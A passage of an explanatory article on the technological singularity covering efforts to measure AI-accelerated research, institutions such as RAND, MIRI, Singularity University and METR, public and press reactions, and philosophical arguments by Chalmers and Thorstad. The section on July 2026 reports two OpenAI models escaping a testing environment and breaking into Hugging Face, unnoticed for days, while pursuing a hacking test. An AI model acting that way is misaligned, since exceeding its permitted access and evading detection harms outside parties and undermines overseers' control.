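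Another reply is that each point has become harder to gain, as each doubling did in computer chips, so the index might have slowed down without help from AI. This is plausible, but on its own it would be almost impossible to refute, because someone who expects a loop could cite a rising slope as proof and attribute a flat one to harder problems.

Measuring the effort that goes into each point would help distinguish the two explanations. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the computing power behind models released since 2024 and how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Without the computing figures, outsiders can only guess how fast algorithms are improving. If each point takes more and more total effort and AI supplies a growing share of it, then there is a feedback loop that the flat slope doesn't show. AI has added little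 if people and experiments still account for nearly all the effort.

Companies could measure the effect of AI more directly by giving the newest model to randomly chosen research teams and an older one to the rest. They could then compare how much the teams improve a training method, rather than how much code they write. The paper also suggests a cheaper but less reliable option, which is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. Their answers would show whether more AI researchers would be useful or would mostly be held up by a lack of computing power.

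A shortage of chips or money would be the most severe test of a self-sustaining loop. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view had changed several times during the investigation.

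## Which institutions have studied accelerating change?

METR is one of a group of organisations, most founded since 2020, that measure and forecast AI progress. Earlier institutions had other purposes. Some advised governments on particular technologies, and a few tried to explain acceleration, promote it or bring about a singularity.

### Advisers to the American government

The US Army Air Forces started Project RAND at the Douglas Aircraft Company in 1945 to keep scientists working on military problems after the war. RAND became an independent non-profit in 1948 and relied mainly on Air Force contracts for years afterwards. Weapons took so long to develop that planners needed some idea of what would be possible a decade later, and RAND developed the Delphi method as one way to forecast this.

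Herman Kahn left RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. The institute depended on government contracts at first, particularly for civil defence research. Its best-known work on technology is *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred expected inventions. Kahn died in 1983, and the institute later became a conservative think tank in Washington that works mostly on foreign and defence policy.

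Neither body did much to test whether technology as a whole was speeding up, and RAND's 1964 study took it for granted.

Congress made a similar assumption when it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. The law's first finding was that technology "continues to change and expand rapidly", so legislators needed their own experts to explain the consequences. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans chose the topics, and the office produced about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. It studied what a given technology would do and how Congress could respond, which did not require it to decide whether technological change was accelerating.

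OTA closed in September 1995. Republicans had won both houses of Congress the previous autumn and had promised to cut Congress's own spending. The office cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of that spending, but closing a whole agency was a visible cut. Critics said that its reports duplicated work done elsewhere and often took a year or two, which was too slow for many votes. Some Republicans had distrusted the office since the 1980s, when it published sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive it by funding it again.

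### The Foresight Institute and the Acceleration Studies Foundation

Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, the year Drexler published *Engines of Creation*. The book was about nanotechnology, by which Drexler meant machines that build things atom by atom. According to the institute's history of itself, he argued that commercial and military competition would push important technologies to the limits set by physical law, though nobody could say with confidence when. His argument therefore didn't depend on a growth curve, and unlike Kurzweil he gave no dates.

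Foresight raised money from technology entrepreneurs and from members, some of whom pledged five years of support. It has held research conferences since 1989 and awarded prizes for nanotechnology since 1993. In 1996 it offered a $250,000 prize for a working robotic arm and computing device on the nanometre scale. Twenty years later, nobody had claimed it. The institute now funds work on AI and other technologies as well.

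John Smart's Acceleration Studies Foundation came closest to making acceleration itself a field of study. Smart founded it in 2003 as the Institute for Accelerating Change, and Nanotechnology Now (2003) reported his announcement that "accelerating change is a fact". The foundation held three conferences at Stanford University between 2003 and 2005, the second with the software company SAP as lead sponsor. In *Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), it claimed a community of 3,100 people, including technologists, executives and academics.

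Smart thinks acceleration began shortly after the Big Bang and probably happens on every planet with intelligent life. In his account, the most complex systems keep speeding up because they shrink and replace physical activity with information. He expects advanced civilisations to turn towards "inner space" instead of colonising the stars. The Acceleration Studies Foundation accepts that scientists have yet to validate the processes it describes. Korotayev's finding that cosmic development slowed for billions of years is one reason for doubt. Because the foundation starts by declaring acceleration a fact, it is also poorly placed to discover that some technologies are slowing down.

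The foundation stopped running its conferences after 2005 and later focused on research and teaching, because other organisations had begun to hold similar events. It is now part of the Evo-Devo Institute, which Smart's circle started in 2008.

### How the Singularity Institute changed its purpose

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. They wanted to cause a singularity that started with self-improving AI.

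Six months earlier, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) had proposed such an institute. It would build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than people and redesign itself until it was more intelligent. Yudkowsky's target date was 2010, and preferably 2005. He chose these dates because he thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to destroy humanity, so AI had to arrive first. He did not get them by extending a trend. He called the plan an "interventionist timeline" because it described how to change the future instead of predicting it.

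He hoped that free, open-source AI tools for writing and debugging software would attract an industry, as the free operating system Linux had. Outside programmers and companies would then improve the tools, which would speed up work on the seed AI. He also expected political opposition and wrote that supporters should resist regulation of AI or evade it, and that the project could move to Australia or China if necessary. By September 2000 he had dropped the idea of an industry in favour of a small private team.

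The institute's founders soon changed their minds about speed. Malo Bourgon, the current chief executive of the institute, now known as MIRI, explains in a strategy update that they had assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality, so a very intelligent machine would behave well without much help. Yudkowsky came to think he had been "completely wrong" about this. Around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of giving such a machine goals that are good for people, which researchers now call the alignment problem.

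Documents from the time make the change look more gradual. The institute's first tax filings, quoted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for benevolent. In 2001 his notice in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* listed Friendly AI among the Singularity Institute's subjects, but said its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity". So the founders were already working on how to make AI benevolent while they were still in a hurry to build it. They probably stopped hurrying later, once they thought the problem was much harder.

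None of this depended on technology speeding up in general, because the institute's hopes and fears both came from Good's hypothesis.

### Seven summits and the sale of a name

The institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and the investor Peter Thiel matched donations to it up to $100,000 that winter. Kurzweil and Thiel helped it start the Singularity Summit, which was first held at Stanford in May 2006. The summit took place every year until 2012, and its subjects included robotics, medicine and brain-computer interfaces.

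Joshua Fox, a supporter of the institute, wrote in *The Singularity Wars* that the summit had always been "off-topic" for it. Yudkowsky cared about the intelligence explosion and Kurzweil about accelerating change, while the other speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them. Yudkowsky's post separating three schools of thought about the singularity appeared on the institute's blog about three weeks after the second summit. The institute listed Kurzweil as a board member for several years, but a comment below Fox's article, citing the board's minutes, says that for most of that time he didn't know he was on the board.

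The Singularity Institute had practical reasons to continue the summit. According to the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), the summit attracted about 1,000 people, was starting to make a profit and occasionally brought in new researchers. A conference on the alignment problem alone would presumably have sold far fewer tickets.

In December 2012 the institute sold the summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org to Singularity University. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director at the time, said in the sale announcement (Singularity University, 2012) that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000, when the institute began to study self-improving AI. He planned to spend the proceeds on technical research and was looking for mathematicians.

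The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that it wanted to avoid confusion with Singularity University and that researchers had said they would feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. Yudkowsky has since written that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law" and advised readers to forget the word.

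MIRI then worked on the mathematics of how a highly intelligent machine should reason, and from 2017 also on a more practical engineering programme. Its leaders said in 2020 that the newer programme had largely failed, and in 2023 they decided to put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI (2024) wrote that an extinction-scale catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended the most advanced AI research. Yudkowsky, who had once planned to move abroad to escape AI regulation, now wanted a worldwide ban on large new training runs. He still expected machines to surpass people, but no longer thought anyone could make that safe in time.

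### Singularity University sells acceleration to executives

Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, who ran the X Prize Foundation, founded Singularity University in September 2008 with several others. It rented space at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, and Google was an early sponsor. NASA (2009) at first named the centre's director as a founder too, then clarified that he had only hosted the founding conference and offered advice.

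Singularity University was never an accredited university. From the start it offered a nine-week summer programme for graduates, three-day courses for chief executives and ten-day courses for managers. The balance shifted towards executive education after it became a for-profit company, which Orlotti (2018) dates to 2013. The courses covered AI, biotechnology, energy and other fields that the company called exponential. Fox thought they had little to do even with Kurzweil's singularity, because they dealt with the next few years of technology, and he reported that Yudkowsky's word for this was "technoyay".

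Bloomberg Businessweek's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University has lost Google funding* (2018) reported allegations of sexual assault, theft and discrimination. It also said the company had dismissed 14 of its roughly 170 staff and suspended the summer programme after Google withdrew its money. Vivek Wadhwa, who had run the faculty until 2013, told the magazine it had become "a moneymaking corporation". Singularity University replied that Google had reduced its funding for the programme, and many of the accusations concerned a predecessor organisation and people who had since left.

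Singularity University's chief executive left in November 2019 amid further staff cuts, according to Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*. By 2023 new managers were trying to expand the business again. Singularity University taught many people about the idea of acceleration but did little research on whether the idea was true.

### Institutions that measure and forecast

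Most of the evidence on recent AI comes from a small group of research organisations.

| Organisation | Founded | Best-known work | Main funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 (closed 2024) | Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) | Oxford University and donors |
| AI Impacts | 2014 | Surveys of AI researchers | MIRI at first, then other donors |
| Epoch AI | 2022 | Data on AI training and the capabilities index | Mostly Open Philanthropy |
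| METR | 2022 | Time horizons | Donations |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | Panels of experts and skilled forecasters | Mostly Open Philanthropy |
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | *AI 2027* | Donations |
| Forethought | 2025, in its present form | Papers on the intelligence explosion | Donations |

The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed within Oxford's philosophy faculty, had the widest interests. Its staff studied pandemics, nuclear war and the distant future as well as AI. Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong studied S-curves there, and Armstrong also organised the grading of Kurzweil's predictions. In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring. It later decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024. In its final report, the institute blamed growing administrative obstacles within the university.

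The others concentrate on AI, although some use the history of other technologies as evidence. AI Impacts, for example, wanted to know how likely a sudden jump in AI was, so it looked for such jumps in 37 technological trends. It found ten that each brought more than a century of progress at the previous pace, including the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic.

Technology at large has received more attention from academics who don't usually describe their subject as acceleration. The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, hosts the Performance Curve Database, which supplied most of the cost records for the tests of Moore's and Wright's laws. Doyne Farmer, who worked on those tests, moved from Santa Fe to Oxford in 2012 and continued them there. Smart's organisation has proposed its own project on why some of these curves rise faster than others and when they will level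 off, but in 2025 it was still looking for funding.

### Do funders and shared staff shape the questions?

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest common funder. Its money comes mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had given MIRI almost $15 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum, and also supported the Future of Humanity Institute, AI Impacts, Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute. Roodman's and Davidson's studies of explosive growth were its own projects. It became interested in economic history because it wanted to know what advanced AI might do, so a donor's concern about AI helps to explain why this literature is so large.

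Researchers at these institutions have studied similar questions but reached different conclusions. Ben Garfinkel was at the Future of Humanity Institute when he criticized the hyperbolic reading of history that Roodman was modelling for Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy supported both sides, which suggests that it did not want only one conclusion.

People also move between these organisations. Muehlhauser went from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, where he evaluated the Hudson Institute's old forecasts, and Davidson went from Open Philanthropy to Forethought. Daniel Kokotajlo worked at AI Impacts and then OpenAI before he founded the AI Futures Project. Researchers who think AI will soon transform the world are more likely to apply for such jobs, and colleagues who share that view may not notice its weak points. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to counter this by recruiting sceptics.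 In one of its studies, people who were worried about AI and people who weren't discussed their differences for several weeks, and neither group changed its views much.

Funding from AI companies creates a more direct conflict of interest. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI built to test AI models, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this until OpenAI announced its results in December 2024. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with them. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was keeping some back as a check.

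Two of Epoch AI's researchers, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, left in 2025 to help found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They now have a financial interest in the explosive growth they wrote about in a 2023 paper, though they may have helped found the company because they believed the forecast.

METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepts free model access and computing credits from them. Its funding includes about $17 million from the Audacious Project, which pools large donations and supported METR and RAND together in 2024. METR still depends on the companies' cooperation. It could not have spent eleven weeks at Anthropic without an invitation, and a company that disliked its findings could refuse to invite it back.

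## How has the public received the idea of a singularity?

By the time the Singularity Institute changed its name in 2013, the word "singularity" had spread well beyond researchers. Most people came across it in magazines, films and Kurzweil's books, usually in a story about machines that escape human control or make people immortal. These stories rarely included arguments about growth rates. The word made headlines in July 2026, when two of the best-known people in AI said the singularity had arrived.

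### From science fiction to the cover of *Time*

Vernor Vinge used the idea in his novels and his 1993 paper, and at first it circulated mainly among science-fiction readers and technologists. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought a related fear to a much larger audience in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000. Joy had met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and found his forecasts hard to dismiss. Joy expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030, which means a doubling every 18 months for thirty years.

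Joy worried most about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products, unlike bombs, might copy themselves and spread. He also thought that small groups could misuse these technologies without the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons require, and he proposed that scientists give up some lines of research. Copying is different from self-improvement, since an engineered virus can multiply without getting better at designing viruses. Joy's warning could therefore be right even if Good's hypothesis is wrong. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied that Joy had left society out of his forecast. Genetically modified food had also seemed unstoppable, they said, until public opposition slowed it.

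Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* became a *New York Times* bestseller in 2005. Reviewers tended to find the book more enjoyable than convincing. In the *New York Times*, Janet Maslin admired its boldness but found much of it unrealistic, and in *Nature*, the physicist Paul Davies advised readers to be very skeptical of it.

In February 2011 *Time* put the idea on its cover with the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Lev Grossman's article treated the singularity as a serious hypothesis, but the headline turned it into a claim about immortality. Kurzweil had calculated the 2045 date from the falling price of computing, while his hopes for very long lives depend on separate forecasts about medicine.

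Films gave the public a darker picture. Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’* mentions *The Matrix*, *Transcendence* and *Ex Machina*, in which machines outsmart people and become hard to control. Audiences seem to have absorbed that picture. Kelly (2017) wrote in *The AI Cargo Cult* that people at his talks most often asked whether AI would become so much smarter than them that it would take their jobs and drive them extinct.

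Journalists often treated different versions of the singularity as the same idea. In the *New York Times*, Markoff (2016) wrote that the singularity was "predicated on Moore's Law", which seemed about to stall. This was a fair objection to Kurzweil's dates but not to Good's argument. After ChatGPT appeared, Axios' *The singularity is here, again* (2023) reported that the idea was "having a new moment". A Gizmodo headline, *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’*, used "the Singularity" as another name for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, though under Good's hypothesis AGI would at most be the start of the singularity.

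### Is it a religion in technical dress?

The best-known joke about the singularity is that it is "the Rapture for nerds", a phrase that Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) helped spread. Many American evangelicals expect a Rapture in which believers rise to meet Christ and escape the troubles of the last days. The joke implies that technologists tell the same story with a computer in place of God.

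Gizmodo's *Why the Singularity isn’t going to happen* compares the singularity with Heaven. It describes meeting an enthusiast who claimed that eating potato chips after the singularity would bring "sublime ecstasy". The journalist Erik Sofge called the idea a "faith-based initiative". George Dvorsky objected to that description in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with Ramez Naam, because he thought people could lose the ability to understand and control their technology.

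Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more careful comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He studied popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec and found in them the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The ancient writers were unhappy with a world divided between good and evil, and expected a new one in which the faithful would have perfect bodies. In the modern version, people escape the weakness of their bodies by moving their minds into machines. Geraci did not offer this as proof that the forecasts were false. He was more interested in their effects, such as winning attention and money for robotics.

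The comparison fits Kurzweil much better than Good, because Kurzweil offers a date, a transformation and an escape from death, while Good's five steps include no date and no promise of salvation.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) likens modern fears of technological doom, including nuclear war, to Christian movements that expected the Last Judgment, but accepts that each prediction needs to be judged on its own reasoning. A forecast can closely resemble prophecy and still be true. Nuclear weapons can destroy cities, however religious people's fear of them may sound. Still, a long record of failed prophecies is a good reason to ask for strong evidence and to ask believers in advance what would change their minds.

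Other critics focused less on religion. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, thought the idea spread because it was slightly plausible scientifically and ended with the thrilling prospect of robots ruling us. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) objected on political grounds that talk of future machines drew attention away from companies already using AI to spy on and manipulate people. It quoted Peter Thiel as saying that people spent too much time thinking about climate change and too little thinking about AI. Both criticisms may explain why the idea became popular, but neither shows whether AI systems could design better ones.

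### Altman's "gentle singularity"

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" but that most people had hardly noticed. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes.

- **Research.** Scientists use AI to discover better ways of building AI. Altman called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said it was not the same as an AI system updating its own code without people.
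- **Money.** AI products create economic value, which pays for more chips and data centres, which run more powerful AI.
- **Robots.** People build the first million humanoid robots. The robots then run mines, lorries and factories, and build more robots, chip factories and data centres. This loop was still a forecast.

The first two loops in Altman's essay needed people and investors, so he was far from claiming that machines had taken over their own development.

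Altman's essay draws on all three of the schools that Yudkowsky distinguished in 2007. Its "larval" self-improvement comes from Good's intelligence explosion. Altman also wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon", the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nobody outside can see. That suggests Vinge's unpredictable future, but Altman predicted that living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable". His description of progress as "one smooth curve" is closest to Kurzweil's view. An exponential curve has no point where it changes abruptly, so it is unclear what event Altman thought had started.

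Fortune (2025) reported that Altman's essay caused a stir online, and that some readers wondered what OpenAI had discovered while others accused him of hype. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says nearly 600,000 people read the essay and criticizes it for presenting AI as "all upside". That is a little unfair, since Altman mentioned whole classes of jobs disappearing and the harm a small flaw could do across hundreds of millions of users.

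Zvi Mowshowitz made a stronger criticism in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, noting that people also loved their families and swam in lakes in 1000 BC. He argued that these examples of Altman's mean only that people will still be alive. He also objected that Altman's plan for safety began with "solve the alignment problem" without saying how, and that people can't adapt to something that kills them, though Altman had assumed they could adapt to almost anything.

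Altman wrote in his essay that scientists were already reporting that AI made them two or three times as productive. Robin Hanson questioned this figure, one of the few in the essay, by asking why the scientists' wages had not risen by as much. Wages can lag years behind output, so the lack of a matching rise does not refute the scientists' reports. But those reports were only estimates of their own productivity, which people often misjudge.

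### The declarations of July 2026

A year later the claims became bolder. Shivam lists several in *AI singularity explained*. On 23 March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had effectively arrived. On 20 May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity", and described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. Elon Musk had been saying since January that the singularity was already here, and on 22 July he posted "We are in the Singularity" on X. In a podcast released on 25 July, Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity" and added that it would be "hugely positive" for the world.

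The remarks were much more alarming because, days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The models were looking for material that would help them do well in a test of hacking skills. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Musk was replying to a post that mentioned the break-in. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), Altman used the same podcast to criticise the "quite terrifying" visions of other AI companies, which he did not name.

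On 23 July two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require AI developers to build in a way to shut down dangerous models. More than 1,100 researchers, many of them at the leading companies, asked governments to prepare ways to slow AI development in case automated research began to move too fast for the institutions that monitor it.

### Who agreed, and who did not

Most researchers reporters asked disagreed with Altman. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed his own claim. Altman had recently said that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, an odd forecast if machines were already driving their own progress. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

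James Barrat, who has written books about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman but shared none of his optimism. He thought the Hugging Face break-in showed that AI had "slipped from our control".

The break-in is some evidence about whether people can control AI systems. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, replied in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that people can still switch these systems off. They can do so only once someone notices that something is wrong. TechCentral points out that nobody stopped the attack while it was happening, and that OpenAI did not identify its own models as the source until days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, said the cause was badly designed security,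 and that other organisations manage security well.

The attack is not evidence of self-improvement. Riemer and Peter (2026) note in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that the model was identical before and after the attack, because today's models do not learn while they run. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, added that the models were pursuing a task people had given them and had not chosen their own goals.

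Riemer and Peter go too far when they conclude from this that current AI cannot be recursive in the relevant sense. Good's machine only had to design a better machine, not change itself, and a model with fixed internal settings could do that if it were capable enough. Their better argument is that people still start each round of training and supply much of what it needs.

Nick Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thought AI's inability to keep learning was holding it back. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him comparing AI to a brilliant new recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". He also warned that people might not notice the singularity when it came, just as someone falling into a black hole could cross the event horizon without feeling anything. If he is right, the apparent normality of daily life is only weak evidence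 against Altman's claim.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thought that people could identify a singularity only in hindsight. He and Altman both noticed that an exponential curve always looks steep ahead and flat behind. If a quantity doubles every year and is now 100, it was about 3 five years ago and will be 3,200 in five years, when 100 will look as small as 3 does now. Altman used this to reassure readers that the change would feel gradual. Seth drew the more useful conclusion that feeling we have reached a critical moment is not evidence that we have, because people would feel this at every point on the curve.

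### Five meanings of one word

Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term, then rejected their claim under several definitions. Whether the claim is true depends on the definition, as the table shows.

| What "singularity" could mean | Closest to | State of affairs in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people build better AI | Altman's essay | Already happening |
| AI designs its own successors with little human help | Good's loop | Not yet |
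| Machines far surpass people at every intellectual task | Good's ultraintelligent machine | Not yet |
| Nobody can foresee or control what comes next | Vinge | Disputed, with no agreed test |
| People merge with machines | Kurzweil | Not yet |

Altman's claim is true under the first meaning, which is the least dramatic. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) uses a definition close to that one, in which the singularity is the moment when machines "begin accelerating their own evolution". It also reports that people still chose research goals and checked results, so the industry had not achieved full recursive self-improvement.

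For the third row, Marcus relied on ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. He counted at most two that AI could do. AI has advanced quickly in mathematics since then. According to *Is This the Singularity?* in the newsletter Telling the Future, OpenAI announced in September that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Success in one field would still not meet Good's definition.

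Two South African experts interviewed by TechCentral both used recursive self-improvement as the test for a singularity, but they differed on whether it had started. Steven Boykey Sidley, an investor, said that it had, because Claude would design and write the next version of Claude. That was a forecast, and writing most of a company's code is only part of designing a new model. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist, was not confident that it had started. He observed that much of the evidence would be inside the companies, so the public would partly depend on what they chose to disclose.

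Some people use the word even more loosely. The writer Katherine Dee argued that the singularity had already happened, and mentioned that she was typing on an iPhone while looking at 3D images of her unborn children. Freddie deBoer, in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, responded by citing infant mortality. About 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday in 1900, about 20 in 1970 and a little under 6 today, so most of the improvement came before the digital age. This is a good reply to the view that all technology is advancing rapidly, but it has little bearing on whether AI systems are speeding up AI research.

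The vocabulary has kept shifting. Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers "the AI exponential". Later in 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that "Superintelligence is arriving" and said that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. In November Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) still used "the Singularity" as a heading for the views of six executives, researchers, futurists and philosophers.

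### What opinion polls ask

Pollsters usually ask about AI that people already encounter in daily life, or about rules for the companies that build it. Three surveys from 2025 come closest to addressing the speed of change.

| Pollster | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% equally both |
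| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop as fast as possible |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

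The questions in the table are paraphrases. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. That is higher than the median of 34% across the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025, and much higher than South Korea's 16%.

None of these three surveys included a question about the singularity itself. Gallup's question is the closest to whether AI is moving too fast, but respondents had to choose between speed and safety rules, and someone could choose the rules without thinking AI is moving too fast. The Future of Life Institute's question is the closest to Good's hypothesis because it mentions superhuman AI. The institute campaigns for limits on such systems, and its question is about what people want developers to do. People can oppose superhuman AI because they expect it soon or simply because they dislike the idea,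 so the 64% figure does not measure how many of them believe a singularity is coming.

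## What have researchers made of the singularity?

Most AI researchers avoided the idea of the singularity until well into the 2010s. By September 2026, some of the best-known scientists in the field were asking governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. Surveys suggest that the typical researcher's views changed less, and mostly about when machines will match people rather than what would happen next.

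### Two sceptical verdicts in 2008 and 2009

The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* devoted a special issue to the singularity in June 2008. Its introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, rejected Kurzweil's hope that some people now alive would live indefinitely, and complained that the debate had "too much fixation on death avoidance". The editors mostly chose contributors who had not already taken sides. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were confident that a machine would one day be conscious, but doubted that people could upload their minds in time to escape death. The philosopher Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, called the story of the singularity "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". Gordon Moore, another contributor, thought a singularity unlikely ever to occur, according to Stanford's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*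 (2010).

Much of the issue was about consciousness and immortality, but Good's argument doesn't depend on either. A machine could design better machines without being conscious or making people immortal. The contributors' doubts therefore count more against Kurzweil's version of the singularity than against an intelligence explosion.

A few months later, in February 2009, a panel of AI researchers considered the explosion itself at a meeting in Asilomar, California. The president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, had convened the panel in 2008. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, its chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. They described the explosion as computers designing computers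 more intelligent than themselves, and associated the singularity with Kurzweil.

Their interim report gives almost no reasons for this scepticism. It mentions that AI scientists found progress in their field "somewhat disappointing", which is a reason to expect human-level AI to arrive late but little evidence of what such AI could do. The group that studied these questions suggested explaining to the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. That confidence is a little odd, given that some panellists also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better.

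### Chalmers turns the idea into premises

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave academics a precise argument to dispute. He used "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as people, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI within centuries.
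2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within further decades.
4. There will therefore be AI++ within centuries.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers meant anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A war, a ban or a simple lack of interest could do this. The argument includes no date in this century and no growth curve, so it is much closer to Good's than to Kurzweil's.

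Chalmers defended the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. Someone who thinks that minds need more than the right physical workings can reject this. The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if improving it produces more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is, since engineers can improve the training method or train for longer. Copying a brain might not be, because people could do it without understanding how the brain works.

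The third premise requires each machine to improve on its own design by enough to keep the process going. Good's argument has a gap here because the improvements might keep shrinking. Chalmers filled it with a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence is more than ten times its starting level after 25 rounds. Chalmers's argument works even if intelligence is not a single quantity, as long as some ability improves itself in this way and other abilities we care about rise with it.

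In 2012, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published a symposium of 26 responses to Chalmers's article, including Hutter's paper on speed and intelligence explosions.

### Thorstad's objections and the answers to them

The philosopher David Thorstad argued against the growth assumption in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a 2022 working paper later published in *Philosophical Studies*. He rejects the hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks that such a strong claim needs strong evidence and that its defenders have not supplied any.

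Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by pointing out that people of modestly different ability, such as Alan Turing and an average person, can design very different systems. Thorstad replies that this example covers a small range of human ability, and that the relationship might fail long before machines were a hundred times more intelligent than people. This seems right, so Chalmers's third premise is a conjecture about levels of intelligence that nobody has observed.

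Thorstad also gives reasons to expect growth to slow.

- **Ideas get harder to find.** He cites the growing number of researchers needed to keep Moore's law going.
- **Bottlenecks remain.** If one part of the process improves slowly, fast improvement elsewhere does little good.
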